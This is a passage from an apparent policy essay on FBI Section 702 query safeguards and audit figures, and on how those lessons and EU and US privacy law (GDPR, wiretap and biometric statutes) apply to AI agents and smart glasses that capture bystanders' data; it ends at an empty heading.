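In September 2023 the FBI extended prior approval by a lawyer to query batches of every size. The 2024 act then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every query that the FBI identifies as a U.S.-person query, except in emergencies. Batch approval has the clearest result of any repair on record. Justice Department reviewers had found tens of thousands of noncompliant queries in batch jobs from 2019 to 2021, and have found only a few since September 2023. Staff kept using the batch tool, running 673 queries with it in the year to November 2024 and 3,486 in the following year. Most of the few remaining errors came from misunderstandings between the lawyer and the employee about which search the lawyer had approved.

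Who gives the approval may also matter. After the 2024 act, the FBI let only lawyers approve these queries, although the law also allowed supervisors to. It later considered letting supervisors approve some of them. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) examined the FBI's record under the new law in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) and was wary of that change. Compliance had improved while lawyers were in charge, so the switch would have altered one of the conditions behind the improvement. After seeing a draft of the review, the FBI told the inspector general that it would keep the rule for now but might still change it.

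In 2022, after several high-profile incidents, the FBI began requiring senior approval for searches that concern politicians, journalists and religious figures, and the 2024 act kept the rule. A lawyer must approve a search for a prominent religious figure, and the FBI's deputy director must approve one for a politician or a member of the media. An earlier version also covered people with ties to American universities, but Congress left them out of the act and the FBI dropped the requirement. These searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI has not studied why, though it suggested operational need and growing familiarity with the rules as reasons. Auditors have found few violations in these searches, but the rise shows that senior approval has not made them rare.

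A different kind of permission, the court order, failed completely. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get one before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crime. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which the law required it. The rule covered a narrow class of searches, and employees had to notice when it applied to theirs. The 2024 act replaced it with a ban on searching solely for evidence of crime, with exceptions for threats to life or serious injury and for material that the government must preserve or produce in litigation. The FBI still ran 1,081 such searches using Americans' identifiers in 2025, including repeats. It says it had more material to produce for defendants that year, and the Justice Department has reported no improper search of this kind since the act.

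### Checking afterwards

Justice Department lawyers once audited only a small part of the FBI's searches. Each year they visited a selection of field offices and usually examined 90 days of searches at each. They gave priority to large offices, so some small ones waited four years for a review. A misunderstanding could spread through an office long before anyone corrected it.

Today at least three people examine every U.S.-person query that the FBI identifies. A supervisor or lawyer approves it beforehand, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer review it afterwards. The law gives the department 180 days for its review, but both teams check the logs every week. The department's lawyers can see the search term, the date, the employee's name and the written reason. The FBI's own audit team has only seven people, so full auditing became practical only after the other changes had reduced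 the number of searches from the millions run in early 2021.

The FBI also strengthened its training and discipline. Since 2022, employees who use the data have had to take training every year; previously they repeated it only when the procedures changed or after a violation. In June 2023 the FBI adopted a scale of penalties. Employees who make a negligent search may lose access until they have retrained, and those who are repeatedly negligent within 24 months can lose their posts. If the FBI suspects that employees acted recklessly or deliberately, it suspends their access immediately and refers them for investigation. Since July 2024, the people who approve searches have faced consequences too, and the FBI considers the compliance work of field office heads in reviews that affect their bonuses and promotion. DOJ OIG judged that the penalties had probably improved compliance but could not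 measure by how much.

### A search that looked like a filter

All of these safeguards depend on the computer system recognising a search. In one of the FBI's main systems, staff had been able to bypass them since 2014 with a tool called the participants filter, apparently without realising that using it counted as a search.

Suppose an agent searches for the purchasing manager, who corresponds with Ellen. This search needs no special approval. The filter then offers a drop-down list of everyone who has exchanged messages with the manager, with the number of times each person appears. The agent picks Ellen's address and reads her messages. When he picks it, the system runs a new, narrower query with her address as the term, though to him it looks like sorting results he already has. The system does not require a reason or approval, and it keeps no record that he picked her.

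Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter during a visit to a field office in August 2024. In February 2025 the department concluded that each use was a query, told the court, and had the FBI switch the filter off. The FBI brought it back later that year with the usual prompts and a record of each use. Nobody can reconstruct how often staff had used it over the previous decade.

PCLOB thinks the risk to privacy was minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already retrieved. The Justice Department thought that most, though not necessarily all, searches made with the filter would have met the query standard if the first search did. Its investigation found no sign that staff had used the filter to search improperly for information about Americans or sensitive people, or for evidence of crime, but the tool had kept no log of its use that could have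 revealed such searches.

The overlap also matters less than PCLOB suggests. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court treats U.S.-person queries as especially important because they usually serve an interest in one particular American. An agent who picks Ellen from a list has that interest, even if her email was already in his results. The filter let him single her out without meeting the extra conditions for typing her address into the search box.

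### What the figures count

The yearly figures that PCLOB gives for U.S.-person search terms show how much recorded searching has changed:

| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and NCTC together |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's years run from December to November. Its figures count each term once, however often staff used it, so they aren't directly comparable with the half-yearly figures for 2021, which include repeats. The two columns also differ because the one for the other agencies leaves out the NSA's searches of metadata.

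Even so, the FBI's decline is far too large for counting rules alone to explain. In 2022 it recorded about 25 times as many terms as the other three agencies together, but by 2025 it recorded fewer than they did. Its count rose from 2024 to 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress that Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) made public. Part of that increase may come from the participants filter, because the FBI has counted each use of the filter as a query since rebuilding the tool.

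In the first year after the 2024 act, 98.66% of the FBI's U.S.-person queries followed all the rules, and 99.3% met the basic query standard. At the first rate, a year with 7,413 queries would include about a hundred violations. The Justice Department checked every query in the group instead of a sample, which makes this figure much more reliable than earlier ones. One person's errors can badly distort a sample. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the violation rate in the offices under review was 5.29%, largely because one analyst had misunderstood the procedures. Without that analyst's errors, it would have been 1.61%.

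The 98.66% rate covers only the queries that the FBI identified as concerning U.S. persons. An employee who mistakes Ellen's address for a foreigner's will not give a reason, ask for approval or put his query on the list for full audit. Auditors may still catch the error, because they sample other queries and check whether staff labelled them correctly, but the rate excludes any errors they miss. It also excludes the participants filter, which was in use for about ten of the twelve months.

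According to an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, 5,518 and 7,413 should therefore not be treated as totals. The FBI did not track all its queries in either year, though the law required it to, so the analysis concludes that the true totals are unknown. That is arithmetically correct, but it does not cancel the improvement, because the filter was already running in 2022 and its use was missing from that year's figure too. The filter could explain the whole decline only if staff had moved tens of thousands of searches into it, and there is no evidence that they did. The recorded figures are good evidence that staff typed in far fewer Americans' names and addresses, but much weaker evidence of how often staff singled Americans out by any means.

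### What the repairs cost

Fewer searches are good for privacy only if staff have stopped running the unnecessary ones. The Justice Department suggested to PCLOB three other reasons for the decline. Staff have to fill in a long form, write a justification and wait for a lawyer. Frequent reviews produce "audit fatigue", so people avoid searches to avoid being questioned about them. They also fear being disciplined for an honest mistake. Nobody has systematically studied how much each reason contributes, and the inspector general's witnesses mostly relied on what they had seen and what colleagues had told them. Several of them worried that the FBI could miss a threat because somebody decided that a justified search was not worth the trouble.

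The department has also heard that some staff now read through Section 702 data by hand instead of running a query. PCLOB objects that this could be very inefficient. It could also be worse for bystanders. An agent who reads the manager's whole correspondence will see the lines about Ellen's sister, which he might never have seen if he had searched for one shipment. And without a search term, the query log will not show that he was looking for anyone. The evidence is anecdotal, so the practice may be rare, but it is a predictable response to rules that require much more paperwork for searching than for reading.

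Better software could relieve some of the burden, for instance by warning employees before a faulty search goes through. In 2024 Congress ordered a study of technology that would let the FBI monitor compliance in nearly real time. The ODNI-led study concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce such technology within a year. PCLOB describes the FBI's systems as complicated, hard to update and poor at producing information for oversight. For example, the FBI could not tell PCLOB how many sensitive queries or batch queries it had run in the years before 2024. PCLOB recommends prioritizing funding for an overhaul. Until the systems are overhauled, people have to carry out checks that a well-designed system could automate, which contributes to audit fatigue.

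### How far to trust the improvement

PCLOB's staff conclude that the reforms are working so far, though they say it is too early to assess them fully. Their report does not carry the authority of a board decision, because the board lacked the quorum it needed to vote on the findings. A full board approved the project in December 2024, but President Trump removed three members the following month, and Beth Williams was the only member left when the report came out in April 2026.

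DOJ OIG reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, writing that the FBI seemed to have ended the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported that the OIG, having looked at only one year, could not say that the problems were "entirely in the past" and urged the FBI to keep up its controls and training. The court was also encouraged in March 2025, after the Justice Department found that 99.1% of the queries it reviewed in 17 FBI field divisions met the standard.

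These three favourable judgments are not fully independent. The inspector general worked from oversight reports by the FBI and the Justice Department, PCLOB took the compliance rate from the inspector general, and the court relied on the department's reviews. If the department's auditors did not see a kind of search, none of the three bodies could quantify it.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for warrants, mainly objects that nobody audited the searches staff made through the filter, so the reported gain in compliance "cannot be taken at face value". That is a fair criticism of the percentage, but several of the reforms would help even if the percentage were wrong. For example, the opt-in setting prevents accidental searches, and a lawyer who reads a batch request can reject it before it does any harm.

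Chronic underenforcement, as the law professor Emily Berman calls it, is a more basic problem than any one statistic. The court found serious faults in 2011, 2017, 2018 and 2022, and each time the programme continued under revised rules. For years the FBI ignored its duty to seek an order for certain crime searches, yet it kept its access to the data. Outside scrutiny is also limited. The 2024 act let some members of Congress attend the court's hearings, but the Justice Department's procedures forbid them to take notes and restrict what they may discuss with colleagues. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee both objected in November 2025.

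The court's interventions led to changes such as the two-year limit on upstream material and the FBI's separate records of searches for Americans. But agencies mostly had to change their procedures, and seldom had to stop using the data while they did so. The main exception is the end of "abouts" collection, which is also the repair that has lasted best.

### The secret opinion on filter tools

The court's opinion of 17 March 2026, which Senator Wyden said describes serious abuses, may show whether the problem with filters is over. According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, after the Justice Department shut down the first filter, the FBI kept using a similar one, apparently with the department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly have similar tools. If these reports are right, the recorded totals for all three agencies may be too low, and the department's auditors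 knew of a tool whose uses they did not treat as queries. Neither point is certain while the opinion is secret.

Congress had a chance to force its release in the spring. The American Prospect (2026) reported that Wyden wanted a 45-day extension of the law to include a declassification requirement, but Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, objected. That left only the request from the committee's leaders, which the administration could refuse.

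The opinion was still unpublished on 28 November 2026, when Rijo (2026) reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* on a lawsuit to obtain it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, says in its complaint that the government had 180 days to declassify and release the opinion, a deadline that passed on 13 September. EPIC formally requested the opinion in October. ODNI agreed to handle the request quickly but did not answer EPIC's two follow-up messages, and EPIC sued on 24 November.

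## How far the comparison with AI agents holds

If Ruth asks her agent who might be away on Thursday, it can bring up Tom's message about the scan, although she never typed his name. The FBI's participants filter let staff reach Ellen in a similar way. But some of the differences between Ruth and the FBI change what a sensible rule would be.

### What is alike

Tom and Ellen are in much the same position. The surveillance court approved the collection of foreigners' messages, and the NSA obtained Ellen's email because she wrote to one of those foreigners. The agent obtained Tom's message because he wrote to Ruth, who had accepted her provider's terms. Ellen and Tom can't object, because nobody tells them their messages were collected. Most of their protection also has to come after collection, since the NSA and the agent have to take in a message before they can tell what is in it.

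The European Court of Human Rights also put the most weight on the later stages of surveillance in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a judgment on Britain's bulk interception of communications. As the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) explains, the court divided interception into four stages: storing the material, applying selectors, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what they produce. It held that the intrusion grows with each stage and that safeguards matter most when an analyst examines the material.

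The two stores differ in what they contain. In United States v. Hasbajrami (2019), an appeals court compared the store of Section 702 messages to the contents of a mobile phone, which police generally need a warrant to search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note published in the Texas Law Review in 2026, argues in response that the targeting rules confine the store largely to matters of foreign intelligence, so a search for Ellen would show only a small part of her life. Ruth's provider can't make that argument, because her agent's store contains whoever is around her, not people chosen for a purpose. A search for Tom could return a year of his working life.

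US courts have not settled whether searching lawfully collected messages for information about an American requires a warrant. When Hasbajrami went back to the district court, the judge ruled that doing so is a search in its own right and presumptively needs a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court disagrees, partly because of the targeting rules. AI agents have no targeting rules, so even by that court's reasoning there is less reason to leave searches of their stored data unregulated.

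### What differs

Unlike Ruth, a government can use what it learns to put someone in prison, which is a good reason to impose fewer duties on her than on the FBI. But Ruth is Tom's manager and can pass him over for promotion. The analyst who reads about Ellen's sister will probably never meet either woman, whereas an agent's user often knows the people whose data it stores and has some power over them.

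The state may also obtain what Ruth's agent has stored. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes how police investigating a robbery in 2019 made Google produce data on phones that had been within 150 metres of a credit union, and eventually three names. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, in Chatrie v. United States, that the police had conducted a search, so they will normally need a valid warrant for such data. The case concerned a man's records of his own movements, so the Court did not decide whether the courier would have any claim if the police obtained his picture from Ruth's provider. Google has since moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, so a warrant requiring Google to hand them over will now produce nothing. For bystanders, where a provider stores data may matter as much as the warrant rule.

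No court approves a provider's rules before collection starts, whereas the surveillance court approves the rules for Section 702. In this respect, providers are more like agencies working under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that covers much American spying abroad. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the executive branch writes and supervises the rules under that order without a judge's involvement. These rules cover the same subjects as the Section 702 rules, such as retention and masking, but are generally weaker. For example, the FBI has no specific query rules for Americans' data collected under the order. Regulators and ordinary courts can act against a provider afterwards, but the comparison is still a reason not to let providers alone judge their own rules.

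Minimization procedures protect Americans, while a bystander can be anyone, so a rule for agents avoids the errors that come from guessing the nationality behind an email address. But the wider scope also makes it hard to copy the FBI's most successful repair, having lawyers approve every search for an American. Lawyers can do this because the FBI now records only a few thousand such search terms a year. Nearly everything Ruth asks her agent at work concerns some person, and she would soon stop using an agent that required a written reason each time.

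Unlike FBI staff, Ruth has no training and nobody supervises her searches, so the agent has to apply most of the rules itself. According to the student note, current AI systems probably could not meet the agencies' query standard, because they would have to give a factual reason for a search before looking at the data. That seems too pessimistic for an agent with a definite task. Ruth's question about Thursday's staffing, for example, supplies the reason. The problem is real when an agent searches on its own initiative, for instance to prepare a briefing on everyone Ruth will meet that day.

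One clear advantage of agents is that their software can enforce a rule before any person sees the data. A program could cut the courier out of the timetable picture every time, without the audit fatigue that FBI staff complained of. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) makes a similar case for police computers that scan data without exposing it and disclose something only when there is probable cause. But software applies a bad rule just as consistently, as the FBI's old default setting showed. The advantage also depends on the assumption that a machine reading people's data does them little harm.

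### When only a machine reads

American intelligence law mostly does not treat machine reading as a search. The surveillance court approved the NSA's distinction between processing and querying in 2023, according to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*. A year later the court approved a CIA system that automatically mines Section 702 data on arrival but returns results only if an analyst chooses to include it in a query. The court reasoned that the data affects nobody's privacy until someone inspects it or the system puts it to use. The judges said a program could affect an American's privacy without anyone looking at her messages, for example by putting her on a no-fly list.

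The student note turns this reasoning into a general test of "human observability". Many legal scholars hold that a computer can't invade privacy by itself, because the harm comes from exposure to another person who can judge us. The note argues that the no-fly list defeats the simple form of that argument, and proposes asking instead whether an automated action makes private information observable outside the system. If so, the action deserves closer legal scrutiny; otherwise, the information is inert. Under this test, Ruth's agent could index all her mail freely, and the scrutiny would begin when it showed her Tom's message or wrote his absence into the calendar.

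The test works well for a search engine, which only produces results for someone to read. An agent might instead learn about the scan and quietly give Tom's meeting with an important client to somebody else. Everyone can see the new rota, but not that his health was the reason for it. The definition of "observable" includes anything people can interact with, so the rota probably counts. But the test then depends mainly on what the system does to people rather than on what people observe. The test also treats stored data as harmless if nobody has opened it, although a thief or a police officer may do so later.

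Orin Kerr, the law professor whose work the note extends, leaves AI searches out of his analysis because their inner workings are opaque, but his proposal in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) is still useful here. He would measure a search of a large database mainly by how someone set the filter and by what the output reveals, explicitly or by implication. If Ruth asks whether anyone on her staff has mentioned a hospital and the agent answers no, she has learned something about all of them without reading any messages.

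Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, considers a scan's purpose when deciding whether it interferes with people's rights. Police in Bavaria used cameras to read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with police records. When a plate didn't match, the system deleted the record at once and no officer saw it. In 2008 the court held that such a scan did not interfere with the driver's rights, but it reversed that view in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). It reasoned that the police set out to check every car, so they subjected every driver to a police check, even though a machine carried it out. The court kept an exception for data that a system picks up incidentally and deletes immediately, anonymously and without a trace, provided the authorities have no interest in it.

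This distinction suits agents better than human observability does. If the glasses photograph a timetable and immediately delete the courier's image, they fall within the exception. If they compare every passing face with Ruth's contacts, they don't, even when they find no match and keep nothing. An agent told to remember whatever might prove useful could hardly ever rely on the exception, because its purpose covers everything it takes in. The German judgment is a limited model, though, because it concerns the state, and much of its reasoning is about citizens' freedom to travel without the authorities registering their movements. The court also accepted that instant deletion makes the intrusion much less serious, and it let most of the Bavarian law stand.

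### When a model learns from the data

Agencies and providers can also use people's messages to train a model. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman argues that the usual rules make no sense for training. Under the guidelines that implement Executive Order 12333, an agency generally "collects" information when it receives it, and then has to follow rules on keeping, searching and sharing it. Under ODNI guidance from November 2024, an agency that acquires a commercial model does not collect the model's training data, as long as the agency can't access that data in its original form. But if the agency trains the model further on material that the guidelines protect, it must follow the guidelines in full, and the rules on queries may apply to every prompt.

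Feldman objects that training adjusts a model's numerical weights and leaves no copy of any document to find or delete. If the agency had to delete one document, it might have to discard the whole model. Under the sharing rules, everyone who used the model might need clearance for all the material it was trained on. He proposes that compliance depend on "what the user sees", with lighter rules for models whose developers have tested them for leaks and added filters for personal details.

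He concedes that models sometimes memorise and repeat passages from their training data, and that no available safeguard is perfect. More importantly for agents, he accepts that the rules still apply when a model looks things up in an attached database. Ruth's agent keeps Tom's message in such a database, so the argument does not exempt its memory. The argument applies only if the provider also trains a model on her mail. Even then, the difficulty of removing Tom's data from a trained model could equally be a reason not to train on his message.

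### Whether language models defeat the rules

Feldman worries that the old rules will hold back useful models. Just Security published an article in July 2026 raising the opposite worry, that language models will make the rules ineffective. Agencies can keep a message beyond five years if it has intelligence value, and a model could write justifications for keeping messages far faster than staff could. Officials would still have to sign them, but might stop reading them closely. A model could also work out whose name is masked by comparing several reports, without anyone making a formal request. Because a model can search by meaning rather than exact words, an analyst who asked who was organising a protest could get the name of someone who never used the word "protest".

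Most of this is prediction. The article gives no example of an agency using a model in these ways, and any analysis by the surveillance court of AI in the programme is still secret. The article also treats some design choices as fixed properties of language models. Builders decide whether a search by meaning leaves a record, and they could log every message the model retrieves as well as every term somebody types. The court's 2023 ruling already treats automated retrieval for a human reader as a query.

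The point about meaning still holds despite these criticisms, and it matters more for agents than for agencies. Ellen's extra protection begins when someone enters her name or address. But Ruth can bring up Tom's scan with an ordinary question about staffing, so a rule that depends on the words she uses would rarely protect him. To do so reliably, the rule would have to depend on whose information the agent retrieves.

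### Whether minimization excuses the collection

Rules for handling data can make it easier to justify collecting data that nobody should have collected. In *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, Friedman and Citron (2024) write about American police forces that obtain personal data in bulk, often from private companies, about people they do not suspect of anything. They argue that the practice must stop until elected bodies have authorised it, the public knows about it, there is clear proof that it works, courts can review it, and safeguards limit the harm. Minimization is one of those safeguards, so an agency could follow its minimization procedures perfectly and still fail the other conditions.

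In the Big Brother Watch case, for example, the European judges found serious faults in the British system, including the lack of independent authorisation, and ruled against the government. But they accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if the safeguards are good enough. One critic, quoted by the Information Law and Policy Centre, said the judgments meant the "permanent normalization of mass surveillance in human rights terms". Similarly, an AI agent's provider might win acceptance for an always-on microphone by promising to delete the recordings after 30 days, even though the product would work nearly as well if users pressed a button to turn the microphone on.

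Defenders of agents can reply that a useful agent cannot avoid taking in data about other people, just as a driverless taxi cannot avoid registering pedestrians. Limits on recording only partly solve this. Gao and colleagues describe a mechanism that reduces recording between utterances but can still pick up a bystander who speaks during one. A ban on taking in any bystander's data would therefore rule out many helpful agents along with the intrusive ones.

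That reply is right, but it justifies collecting only the data a function needs and keeping it only as long as the function needs it. To guide a blind wearer around a pedestrian, camera glasses have to detect her for a moment. They don't have to identify her or keep a record of her. A provider that answers the objection with a deletion schedule hasn't explained why it needed the recording. The agencies' history supports asking first why the data is needed, since the most lasting fix was the NSA's decision to stop collecting messages that only mentioned a target.

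Some of Friedman and Citron's conditions could apply to providers. A provider can publish what data each function takes in and test whether the function works with less. Authorisation by elected bodies is harder to apply, because no parliament will vote on every new feature, and much of the case for it rests on police powers that Ruth doesn't have. But a provider that profits from collecting more data should not have the final say on how much its product needs. European data protection law already requires organisations to show that they need the personal data they process.

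## What the law already requires

That duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the European Union. It falls on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The United States has no general federal law of this kind. About twenty states have consumer privacy laws, but most were written for companies dealing with their own customers, which Sella-Villa criticizes. American bystanders therefore depend mainly on older rules against eavesdropping and on a few state laws about faces and voices.

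The best current guide to the European duties for camera glasses is the *Statement on Smart glasses*, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted on 13 October 2026. The statement isn't binding, and the Board calls it preliminary. But the Board's members are the EU's national regulators, which investigate complaints and impose fines, so a provider that ignores the statement takes a known risk. Most of the reasoning applies equally to agents that listen or read.

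### When the user has duties

The GDPR does not apply to people engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". Under this household exemption, Ruth can photograph her son's birthday party and send the pictures to his grandmother without giving anyone a privacy notice. She loses the exemption if she posts the pictures on a public account, where an indefinite number of people can see them, or if she uses the glasses for work. She then becomes a controller, alone or jointly with others, and needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the other person's interests. She must also tell people what she is doing and collect only what her purpose requires.

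Tom and the bookkeeper dealt with Ruth at work, so the exemption doesn't cover what the agent did with their messages. Her employer would usually be the controller. The boy at the school gate and the courier are harder cases, which depend largely on how courts read a judgment about a Czech homeowner's camera.

Unknown attackers had targeted František Ryneš and his family several times and broken their windows. He fixed a camera to the house that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The recordings led the police to two suspects, one of whom questioned whether the filming was lawful. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled that the household exemption didn't cover Ryneš's filming. As Mondaq's *All quiet on the home front* explains, the Court reads exceptions to data protection narrowly because they limit a fundamental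 right, and the word "purely" in the exemption supports that reading. A camera that covers even part of a public space is therefore not a purely household matter. The ruling didn't make his camera illegal. According to the CJEU's *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), the law still allows a court to weigh his interest in protecting his family.

Read literally, the judgment covers camera glasses in any street. A wearer could argue that Ryneš's camera recorded one place continuously, while she takes only occasional pictures. The EDPB cites the judgment for a narrow, case-by-case reading, but its examples don't make clear how the law treats someone who films a street and shows the footage to nobody. Some national authorities are stricter. Hamburg's regulator took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and published its findings in September. According to PPC Land's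 *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the regulator compared a commuter wearing the glasses to the operator of a body camera. *Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), also treats filming passers-by as likely to fall under the GDPR.

| What Ruth does | Does the exemption cover her? | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
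| Shares a photo only with a relative or friend | Yes | EDPB |
| Uses the glasses to translate for herself in a private setting | Yes | EDPB |
| Films passers-by in the street | Probably not | CNPD |
| Lets the provider train AI on what the glasses record | No | Hamburg regulator, in PPC Land |
| Posts a video on a public account | No | EDPB |
| Wears the glasses for work | No | EDPB |

### What the provider owes

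The exemption protects the user but not the company that supplies the means of processing the data. In an EDPB example that matches the courier's case almost exactly, a provider can be a controller when it analyses a camera image with other people in it to answer the wearer's question. Ruth's provider may therefore owe the courier all the duties of a controller under the GDPR, even if Ruth herself owes him none for the timetable picture.

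The provider can't meet these duties by telling Ruth to warn people. The EDPB says that controllers should not rely on users' actions to meet their own obligations, including the duty to inform. The provider can require Ruth by contract to give notice, but the courier is not a party to that contract and keeps his rights if she forgets. She also can't explain what happens on the provider's servers, because she doesn't know. Clauses like Google Nest's, which make the owner responsible, would not release a provider that is itself a controller.

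A ruling on body cameras shows how soon people must be told they are being recorded. Ticket inspectors in Stockholm wore cameras that overwrote their footage after one minute unless the inspector pressed a button. A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* reports that the Swedish regulator fined the transport company 16 million kronor (about €1.42 million), a quarter of it for telling passengers too little. The company could have informed passengers later, in many cases up to a month later, if it had not collected the data directly from them. In December 2025 the CJEU held that this was direct collection, so passengers must get the most important information immediately. The CJEU's *GDPR* (2025) explains that a warning sign can give this information, with the rest available somewhere easy to find. The case then went back to the Swedish court. After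 this ruling, a provider has a weak position if it relies on a web page the courier will never look for, even if it deletes his picture within a minute.

Besides giving notice, the provider needs a legal ground for processing the data. Bystanders can rarely consent. To rely on legitimate interest, a controller must have a genuine interest and show that the processing is necessary for it and that the other person's interests don't outweigh it. Hamburg's regulator concluded that bystanders' interests will outweigh the controller's in most everyday situations because the glasses can record covertly. It said an exception may be possible for blind and partially sighted wearers, to be judged case by case.

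Authorities elsewhere have reached similar positions. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium the French regulator published in June, describes the G7 authorities' approaches. The British authority also regards public posting as the end of the exemption, and warns against storing data "just in case". Japan's authority applies its rules on stated purposes to advertising screens that estimate a viewer's age or sex, even if the screen deletes the face image immediately. The compendium creates no new duties, but a company that sells in several of these countries can conclude from it that deleting data quickly won't excuse a purpose it never disclosed.

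CNIL announced its own action plan on 29 June, in a public notice also headed *Smart glasses* (2026). It will carry out legal and technical analysis with other European regulators and consult French authorities that handle matters other than data protection. For now, it advises wearers to tell people nearby that the glasses are in use, to switch off functions they no longer need, and to turn the glasses off wherever they would have to turn off a phone. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't reduce providers' obligations.

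### Training AI on bystanders

A provider that wants to train a model on the courier's picture would be using it for a new purpose and has to justify that separately. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, reports the Board's view that a legitimate interest would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" here. Hamburg's regulator found that neither consent nor legitimate interest would realistically cover uninvolved bystanders. It had to address a 2025 decision in which a Cologne court let Meta train on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Unlike someone who walks past a pair of glasses, those users had accounts, had published the material themselves, and could opt out after an information campaign.

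Meta trains on its European users' AI interactions unless they object. In the Hamburg regulator's view, a wearer who leaves training on loses the household exemption and becomes jointly responsible with Meta for bystanders' data. Ruth could therefore acquire legal duties through a default setting she has never looked at. This is one regulator's reading, and a court might find it too hard on consumers, but a provider can remove the risk by leaving training off until the user turns it on.

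The EU may relax its rules on training AI. According to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026), the member states' governments agreed in October on a Council position that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for training AI. The European Commission had proposed pairing this with an unconditional right to object. The Council's version drops that right and relies on the existing one in Article 21 of the GDPR, under which a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the campaign group noyb, says this would let companies train "without obstacles".

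That goes too far if companies must still show that their interest outweighs the bystander's, a test Hamburg expects them to fail. The Council's version also removes a right that the Commission had only proposed and that people don't have today. Even an unconditional right to object would help few bystanders, because they would first have to find out about the recording. The Council still has to agree a text with the European Parliament before the changes can become law.

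### Recording conversations in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act applies to private people as well as police. It lets someone record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Most states, including New York, follow this one-party rule. About a dozen, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require consent from everyone in the conversation, though the details differ. California's rule covers confidential conversations, meaning those in which a participant can reasonably expect that nobody is listening in or recording. Victims there can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss.

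One-party consent covers Ruth only when she is part of the conversation. If her glasses pick up two strangers talking quietly on a park bench, no one in that conversation has consented, and recording it may break federal law if the strangers could reasonably expect privacy. An agent that listens all day will pick up many such conversations, so its provider can't rely on the user's consent alone, even in a one-party state.

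These laws also protect people's speech but not their appearance. A silent picture of the courier outside the clinic doesn't break wiretap laws, and people on American streets have little other protection against being photographed.

### When the provider listens in

Under California's wiretap law, an outsider who listens to a call needs everyone's consent. The central question in several recent California lawsuits is whether an AI service is such an outsider or just a tool used by a participant, like a tape recorder. Some judges had treated a software company as an extension of its customer unless it used the conversations for its own purposes. Others treat the company as an outsider if it is able to use them that way, whether or not it does.

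In Ambriz v. Google, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued over a Google service that transcribed calls and suggested replies to the staff. Google argued that it couldn't use the calls for its own purposes without its customers' permission. In February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google's ability to train its models on the calls was enough. That August another judge let a similar claim proceed in Taylor v. ConverseNow, which concerns an AI assistant that took a pizza order by phone.

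Makers of meeting note-takers face related claims. Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in August 2025, accusing it of recording people in online meetings who had no Otter account and using what they said to train its systems. The court has since combined the case with similar ones. In Cruz v. Fireflies.AI, filed in Illinois in December 2025, a woman who attended an online meeting says the note-taker analysed her voice without her written permission.

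None of the four cases had produced a decision on the merits by early 2026. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, judges assume the facts in the complaint are true, so their refusals to dismiss the claims against Google and ConverseNow don't establish that either company broke the law. Providers can still act on these rulings, because a provider that has made itself technically and contractually unable to reuse the audio has a much stronger defence than one that only promises not to.

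### Faces and voices

The Fireflies case is based on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which protects bystanders more than any other American law. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing why it is doing so and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, and can recover $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Since 2024, a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects their data in the same way. Texas also has a biometric law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

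An ordinary photograph or sound recording isn't biometric data under the Illinois law, but the law can apply when software measures a face or voice in a way that can identify the person. Many AI note-takers label who said what. Providers can argue that separating "speaker 1" from "speaker 2" within one meeting identifies nobody, but that argument fails if the system recognises speaker 2 again next week. Similarly, the GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify a particular person, with narrow exceptions, so glasses that name strangers must meet a much stricter test than glasses that only detect faces.

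### People who write to the user

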